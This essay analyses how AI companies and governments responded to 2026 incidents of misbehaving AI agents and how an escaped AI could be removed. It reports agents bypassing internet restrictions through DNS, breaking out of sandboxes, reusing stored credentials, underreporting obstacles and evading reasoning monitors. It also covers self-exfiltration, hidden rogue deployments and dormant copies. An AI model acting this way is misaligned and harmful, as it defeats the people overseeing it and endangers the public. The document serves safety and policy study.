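Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research systems, then decided case by case which work could resume. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It did this partly because of the incident and partly because of preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have "Critical" hacking ability, the highest level in the company's safety rules.

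Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued during the pause, while the largest planned runs stayed on hold. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones. Critics pointed out that nobody outside the company could check whether the safety work was complete, and some suspected AI companies would start citing safety to explain disappointing training runs.

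The second pause followed the much less harmful incident of 20 September, when an agent contacted an outside chatbot. The agent was searching for information about a blogger and reached the chatbot through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. After a test question succeeded, it sent 18 more.

Monitoring caught this quickly, but stopping the agent took much longer. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. This caused confusion about whether staff should stop it, and they stopped it about two and a half hours after someone acknowledged the alert. If OpenAI's new 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm applied to this alert, they were about two hours late. Axios reports that OpenAI is aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures", which would remove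 the hesitation, but the automatic stop failed in this case.

OpenAI then responded more broadly than it had in August. It abandoned training the model involved, even though the training was already penalising this behaviour correctly. It also paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the gap was closed and done more testing. OpenAI kept running ChatGPT and the service that lets other companies build on its models.

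The pause ended on 1 October. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* counts the 11 days from the day of the incident. OpenAI decided on the wider pause only after stopping the first run, and disclosed it on 25 September, so most of the work may have stopped for less than 11 days.

OpenAI resumed training without internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of the new environments, and some succeeded. They found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems, reached the internet and found ways to communicate between tasks that OpenAI had meant to isolate. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and reported no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That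 does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit.

OpenAI set the terms of the restart and judged for itself whether it had met them. It published the details in *Securing our frontier model training environment* on 23 October, three weeks after training resumed. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research had reported several new vulnerabilities from a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified this.

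The repairs before the restart mainly addressed containment, which Ajeya Cotra thinks is not enough on its own. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, she calls securing test environments a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and will look for new holes if they still have the same motivations. OpenAI has also changed how it trains its models, for example by rewarding them for being honest about their actions, but outsiders have less evidence about whether that is working.

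### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September, OpenAI said it wouldn't release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) explains that the model fell short at staying within what it was authorised to do and at telling users what it had done. This is some of the best evidence that companies don't tolerate every failure they find. OpenAI gave up a product because of how it behaved in tests, even though its developer conference was about to start and it was competing closely with Anthropic.

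OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, 50 days later. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes safety results from the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The new model performed about as well as the original GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading over time.

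This could be normalization of deviance, since OpenAI rejected GPT-6.1 partly because of poor reporting. But the published comparison is with GPT-6, so GPT-6.2 may still be a large improvement on GPT-6.1. OpenAI also says it released GPT-6.2 with its strongest safeguards yet.

### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic once pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped the pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It has still slowed some of its work since then. After the summer's incidents at OpenAI and in its own tests, Anthropic halted outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It also moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work.

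On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a huge amount of data. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied with progress on safety by January. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay now holds back about as much progress as a three-month delay would have a year ago.

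UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller research projects continued. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to help build more capable ones. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* contrasts this with the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends, and attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors.

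The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the delay, because outsiders never saw the original date and won't see when training begins. Anthropic had also disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors in October, before it listed its shares. Meanwhile, it released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. The post accepts that Anthropic probably postponed something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

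Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of Amodei's announcement. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't prove that investors liked the delay, but they clearly didn't panic. Pausing for a few weeks may cost a company less than its leaders fear.

| Measure | What stopped | What continued | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models planned for release | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Two weeks, with the largest run on hold until 28 August |
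| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | ChatGPT and services for other companies | 11 days, by OpenAI's count |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Release of the model | Work on its successor | Successor released after 50 days |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside hacking evaluations and riskier training environments | Existing products | Several weeks for the training environments |
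| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller research projects and existing products | At least six weeks |

Some people inside the companies want to go further. *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (Exame, 2026) reports on Axios interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' discussions. Staff described unreleased models that were more capable than any on the market but harder to control, and said some might never reach the public. Keeping a model inside the company protects customers from it, but Anthropic accepts that this doesn't remove the risk. It would do little to prevent a rogue deployment, which could begin on the company's own computers.

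OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that AI companies agree to a common limit on capability until they can monitor their models better. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that one measure he suggests is how well a model predicts text. However, companies use different data, and training after the first stage can make a model more capable without changing its score. In his essay, he therefore calls for several measures and common standards. No company has yet agreed to the limit, and a leader who thinks everyone should stop together may see little point in stopping alone.

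### What governments have done

Governments have so far mostly asked for information and promises, and have stopped little. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US Congress. According to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026), the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an out-of-control model. It would also require companies to report incidents and preserve the records. DW notes that even if it passes, the government would still depend on the companies to cooperate.

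On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and not legally enforceable. The next day, an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Amodei thinks voluntary measures are not enough and wants a law that would let a regulator block the release of a model that is too dangerous.

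Laws on reporting incidents are further along:

| Rules | Time allowed for a report | Start |
|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, under its code of practice for general-purpose models | Two to 15 days depending on the harm, with five for a serious cybersecurity breach | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |

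The deadlines matter less than what counts as an incident. California's law covers a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside tests designed to provoke such deception, and only if the behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would not count as a loss of control under the law. A blocked attempt to copy a model's weights would probably not be covered either, unless the model had deceived its developer.

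A company could therefore discover a failed step, attribute it correctly and carry on without telling anyone. OpenAI knew for weeks that its agents had taken over part of a German wiki before it said so publicly. In TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*, the company says that neither it nor the wider AI community has a clear standard for reporting misalignment. That is a fair description of the problem, but OpenAI could have reported the incident sooner without a standard.

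### The Munich putsch

Authorities sometimes punish a failed attempt to seize power lightly, even when they know who was responsible. On 8 November 1923, Adolf Hitler and armed supporters took over a meeting in a Munich beer hall and tried to force Bavaria's leaders to join a march on Berlin. The leaders appeared to agree, then turned against him once they were free. The next day police fired on the marchers and the putsch collapsed. About 20 people died.

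Hitler took responsibility for the putsch at his trial. The court convicted him of treason, but gave him the minimum sentence of five years with the prospect of early release, and refused to deport him to Austria. He was free by the end of 1924, about 13 months after his arrest. He then refounded his party and decided to seek power through elections instead of an armed uprising. He became chancellor in January 1933.

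People detected Hitler's failed putsch and knew who was responsible, but they didn't make the failure fatal to his movement. Their reasons were different from those at AI companies. The judges sympathised with the plotters' hostility to the republic, whereas nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face. The agents also weren't seeking power, so treating them leniently is easier to defend. A company can also delete a model, while the court had no comparable way to eliminate Hitler's movement.

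We also remember this failure because of what came later. The leaders of the Kapp putsch, an attempt to overthrow the German government in 1920, mostly escaped punishment too. Wolfgang Kapp never tried again and died in 1922 while awaiting trial. Leniency gave Hitler another chance, but he also needed an economic crisis and the help of conservative politicians to take it.

The most useful part of the comparison is that Hitler changed his method because the police had shown they could defeat an armed march. Similarly, if an AI or its successors can learn from a failed attempt, a company that closes the route the AI used may only teach it to look for another.

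### Tolerance or a growing response

Companies may have become less tolerant of failures as evidence accumulated in 2026. In June, OpenAI's staff let the evaluation continue. In July the company shut down a family of research models, and in September it stopped work on all its most capable models because an agent had sent some questions to a chatbot. It then held back a release, and Anthropic delayed a model even though no incident had prompted it. Before the Challenger disaster, by contrast, engineers accepted more and more damage.

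The response didn't simply grow with the harm, because the September incident did much less damage than the July attack. OpenAI seems to have been responding to what the incident implied about its controls, or perhaps to the publicity earlier incidents attracted. Either explanation would encourage someone who hopes people will respond to failed steps before they cause serious harm. On this reading, a more serious incident would lead to longer pauses at several companies, and governments might order a shutdown.

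Alternatively, companies may have learned to pause without giving up anything essential. The pauses lasted weeks, the companies decided when they were over, and their main products stayed on sale. OpenAI abandoned the models most directly involved and went on to train others. If so, a more serious incident would lead to another withdrawn model, several weeks of repairs and a restart on the company's own terms. If the model responsible was already earning a lot of money, the company might add safeguards and keep selling it, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol after the July attack.

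The first reading better fits the response to individual models, and the second better fits the response to each company's line of models. OpenAI has twice ended the use or training of a model after recognising what it had done, so *q*, the chance that a failed step is fatal, may be fairly high for a model whose misbehaviour people have identified. But no company has stopped building more capable models, so withdrawing an AI that was attempting a takeover might be only a setback if its successors had the same aims.

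A graver incident might also change fewer minds than we would expect. In a 2024 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 22 participants looked for questions about events before 2030 whose answers would most change their views. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found was expected to close that gap by only about one percentage point. This figure averages over the possible answers, so an alarming answer could have a larger effect. The group was also small. But if the sceptics are typical, many people could accept that an AI had deliberately caused serious harm and still see no reason to stop building more capable ones.

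## Whether a determined response can remove the AI

The chance that a determined response works depends heavily on how far the takeover attempt has got. OpenAI could shut down the model family behind the Hugging Face attack because the models were on its own systems, and its agents weren't attempting a takeover. If an AI attempting a takeover had already copied itself elsewhere, people might accept almost any sacrifice to stop it and still fail.

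### What people would have to remove

To remove the AI, people would have to stop every running copy of the model, which is easy if they know which computers to turn off. They would also have to delete or lock away every stored copy of the weights, since anyone with the weights and enough chips can start the model again. A developer may have several stored copies, including backups and versions saved partway through training.

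Stolen passwords, secret accounts and hidden software can outlast the AI that left them, as OpenAI found on 19 July when agents got back in with a key that earlier agents had stored. Someone the AI had paid or persuaded could also keep its weights on a disk, and another AI system could restart it or continue its work.

Finally, the developer would have to change the training methods that gave the AI its aims, or the next model might make the same attempt. A patch usually doesn't do this. Suppose a company rewards a model for finishing tasks, and the model learns to finish them by any available means, including copying itself to a server where nobody can interrupt it. The company blocks the server, revokes the model's credentials and trains it not to copy itself. These measures prevent one way of escaping interruption, but the company still rewards the model for finishing tasks, however it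 finishes them.

The Institute for Security and Technology lists evidence that AI systems can learn deception from the rewards they get in training, so a successor trained with the same rewards could learn it too. Training a model against the behaviour people caught may also teach it to hide that behaviour.

Cotra points out that researchers may also need to study the model to find out what went wrong. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, a company that received an emergency order under that bill would have to preserve the model's weights and records. Keeping a copy is sensible, and an encrypted one on a disconnected disk does no harm by itself. But someone could steal it, or new managers could decide years later that it was safe to use.

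### An AI on its developer's machines

If the AI is only on its developer's machines, the developer can do most of the work of removing it alone. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes measures ranging from blocking certain users and limiting how often a model can respond to taking the model off the market and destroying it. A prepared company could stop the known copies within hours. Finding every copy may take longer. OpenAI needed ten days to find every known version of the models it shut down in July.

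The main cost of withdrawing a model is lost business, for the developer and for customers who have built products on it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers arrange substitutes in advance and reserve the right in their contracts to restrict a model. They also warn that a company that withdraws a model may fall behind less careful competitors.

In RAND's work on emergency preparedness, Somani and colleagues similarly recommend that developers write clear rules for escalating an incident, practise them regularly, and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. They consider firewalls and malware detection essential but possibly insufficient. They also want governments to agree with developers on what counts as a loss of control, to consider mandatory incident reports, and to protect employees who raise concerns.

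An AI could survive a shutdown at this stage through a hidden rogue deployment. METR judged that the agents of early 2026 couldn't have made such a deployment highly robust, but expected this to change substantially within months.

The other danger is that the company refuses to act. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order, but the bill was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill covers only systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured tests, so it might not have applied to the Hugging Face attack.

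Critics also doubt that the government could act in time. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, calls it "very unlikely" that officials could use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. This objection matters less if the developer cooperates, because its own staff would carry out the order. But if the company resists, the fine may cost it less than losing its best model. Thierer also worries that companies would meet the government's minimum standard and stop competing on safety.

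### Copies on a few outside servers

Once copies have reached outside servers, the developer needs help from the companies that own those servers, and perhaps from courts and foreign governments. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, calls the start of this stage the "self-exfiltration window". During this window, the AI is capable and has escaped, but it still depends on computers that people can identify and hasn't yet built up reserves elsewhere. He expects the window to be short.

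Cutting the power is an obvious way to stop a server whose owner won't cooperate. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state authorities in the US could do this quickly within the law. Colgan and colleagues think a power cut would be most useful in roughly this situation, with a moderately dangerous AI on hardware that people can identify. But officials would first have to locate the AI, and would probably have to go through the courts if the owner refused. Disconnecting a data centre from the grid also might not shut it down, because in two recent cases on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

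Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop an AI and neglect how anyone would do it. Frazier (2026) writes in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that even the decision is unsettled, because it remains unclear who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off, and when using it would be justified.

Shutting down a few servers does little harm compared with missing one that holds a copy of the AI. If investigators have a 99% chance of finding each copy, they have about a 95% chance of finding all the copies when there are five, but only about one chance in 23,000 when there are 1,000.

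The second figure is too pessimistic if the copies are alike, because a scan that recognises one may recognise the rest. But the AI may have disguised them all in a way the scan can't detect. If anyone publishes the weights, deleting every copy becomes practically impossible. O'Brien and colleagues exclude openly available models from their framework because nobody could enforce most of its restrictions on them.

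### An AI spread widely or built into essential services

An AI can become hard to remove because people can't find all of it, or because they can't manage without it. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point says that AI runs on phones, on laptops and in data centres, and that people would have to find all of it before they could shut it down. In an essential service, people may know where the AI is, but turning it off could stop the water or electricity supply.

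RAND's exercise about a cyberattack by rogue AI agents included both problems. By the second round, the agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories. Smith and colleagues report that many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then. Participants wanted to shut down the most dangerous systems and leave the rest running, but thought the US government had little ability to do so. They also lacked a good list of vulnerable infrastructure to disconnect. An effective response would also have required rapid cooperation with China, which some participants had at first suspected of the attack.

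The designers decided how far the agents had spread, but the exercise suggests that experienced officials knew of no adequate plan for a real AI that spread that far.

Gruetzemacher's framework is an attempt to provide the outline of a plan. He separates cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. A response plan can help only in the costly cases, and people have to prevent the impossible ones by preparing beforehand. He divides responses into three classes:

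| Class | What people restrict | Measures against a hostile AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single data centre | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI against it |
| 1 | Significant parts of critical infrastructure | Shutting down computing clusters and networks, with international coordination |
| 2 | Critical infrastructure over wide areas | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic side effects |

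For accidents, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for people to follow, he prefers automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock trading in a crash. A hostile AI would adapt, so he wants people to escalate deliberately and keep each measure in place until they have checked that the danger is over. He thinks the jump from Class 0 to Class 1 would probably be abrupt, because an AI that had spread beyond one data centre would probably be in more than two or three.

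He suggests using each class of response once the damage from the incident is about as large as the damage the response would cause. This keeps responses proportionate, but following it literally could make people wait too long. Suppose a shutdown would cost $1 trillion and would certainly prevent a real takeover attempt from causing $50 trillion in damage. If there is a 10% chance that the warning is real, shutting down prevents $5 trillion in damage on average, so it is worth the cost even if the AI hasn't yet harmed anyone. If the chance is 1%, it prevents only $0.5 trillion on average, and people should look for a cheaper response.

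The decision therefore depends on how sure people are. Gruetzemacher wants extremely high confidence before anyone uses Class 2 measures, and admits that people may not be able to get it quickly. His framework does not cover detection and verification, which may be the hardest part.

### RAND's technical options

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three drastic measures that the US might be able to take alone and at short notice. Vermeer, the RAND scientist who doubts that AI could cause human extinction, still isn't optimistic about any of them.

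The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. At its strongest, the pulse could produce 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long, which could destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field inside to a tenth of its strength outside, and large data centres may be especially well shielded. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take around 150 explosions.

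Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. The electromagnetic pulse might also destroy power grids while the AI survived on shielded machines or restored itself from backups, which would leave people less able to fight it. Vermeer concludes that using a pulse may not be a viable option. If people knew where the AI was, they would do better to cut the power to the data centres running it.

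Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, but the internet has few central points of failure. The US could try to take control of the largest network operators, but most of them are probably abroad. The 12 organisations that run the root servers of DNS, the internet's address system, would be easier to target, since nine have their headquarters in the US. Even if those servers were shut down, stored copies of their records would keep most addresses working for about a day, and a capable AI could bypass DNS altogether.

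Physically cutting connections would be harder to bypass, but there are more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to each other, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 most important exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Some traffic would still get through on private and satellite links.

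Any of these shutdowns could severely disrupt financial systems, public safety and traffic control. Each would only contain the AI, so people would still have to find and delete it, and organise the search without the internet.

Vermeer is slightly more hopeful about specialised software, though nobody has built it. "Digital vermin" would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would find the rogue AI and delete it. But it might need as much independence as its target to succeed, and people could then lose control of it too.

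He concludes that existing tools may not work against an AI that has spread around the world, and that countries could do more if they planned together before a crisis. He therefore considers prevention especially important. His pessimism applies less to an AI on a few known servers, because he deliberately excluded local measures. Gruetzemacher cites his findings and reviewed the study before publication, so their agreement shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

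### What a spread-out AI still needs

An AI that has spread widely still needs chips and electricity. Gruetzemacher argues that it would also need networks, robots and factories to operate on a global scale. A model that normally runs in a data centre might be extremely slow on a collection of home computers. It would have to buy or steal better hardware, and either could attract attention. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments track computing resources, which would make such purchases or thefts easier to notice.

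Defenders can also use AI, and they might have far more computing power than the rogue AI. Vermeer points out that they could run their tools in whole data centres while the rogue AI had to find processing power on other people's devices. This would be a considerable advantage unless the rogue AI had compromised the defenders' tools.

Containment can also make an otherwise hopeless search succeed. Suppose there are 1,000 copies of an AI, their number grows by 20% each day, and defenders then remove 15% of the total. The number of copies still grows by 2% a day, so the defenders never catch up. If people cut the networks so that the AI can no longer copy itself, removing 15% a day leaves about one copy after six weeks. If better tools let defenders remove 30% a day, they could reach that point slightly sooner without cutting the networks.

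Removing the last copies would probably take longer than this, since they would be the hardest to find. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained AI could leave dormant copies on ordinary devices that could restart when people relaxed their precautions. It would then know more about what had gone wrong the first time. People could rule this out almost completely by replacing the affected computers and networks, but he doubts they would accept the cost unless the AI had already done enormous harm.

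A few surviving copies of the AI might not matter much if people kept them away from chips and money. Whether that counts as ending the attempt depends on how long people can maintain the restrictions. An AI that can't act for 50 years is hardly a threat during that time, but governments would have to keep them in place through many changes of leadership.

### How the stage of the attempt changes *q*

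If people are determined to remove the AI, a failure is usually fatal while the AI is still on its developer's machines and usually a setback once it has spread. But people are likely to be more determined later, when the danger is clearer. These made-up numbers illustrate how the two effects could combine:

| | On the developer's machines | On a few outside servers | Spread widely |
|---|---|---|---|
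| People detect the failure | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| They attribute it correctly | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| They decide to end the attempt | 30% | 80% | 90% |
| Their action works | 95% | 60% | 10% |
| ***q*** | **9%** | **31%** | **8%** |

In this example, a failed step is most dangerous to the AI in the middle of the attempt, when the evidence is fairly clear and people can still act on it. The Institute for Security and Technology's warning scale has a similar problem, because it reaches its highest level only when corrective measures have stopped working and few ways to contain the AI remain.

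The order can therefore reverse if people tolerate early failures but respond to late ones with full effort. They could raise the first *q* from 9% to 26% without getting any better at removing AI systems, by deciding to end the attempt 90% of the time instead of 30%.

People could also make late failures more dangerous for the AI by strengthening infrastructure in advance. Gruetzemacher suggests designing robots that stop working unless people regularly renew their authorisation, and giving power plants a physical off switch that hackers can't bypass. He also recommends preparing supplies of food and medicine, because leaders would be more willing to order a shutdown that their people could survive. If these measures raised a late response's chance of working from 10% to 60%, the last *q* in the table would rise from 8% to 46%, the highest of the three.

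The forum post *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses a RAND paper that is optimistic about protecting infrastructure even from a superintelligent AI. The post points out that such protection would also help against people who use AI to seize power, and would make openly available models less dangerous. But many of the measures would do little unless most countries adopted them, and Gruetzemacher can't name an organisation that could manage the work. An AI that couldn't hack a power plant might instead try to persuade the people who run it.
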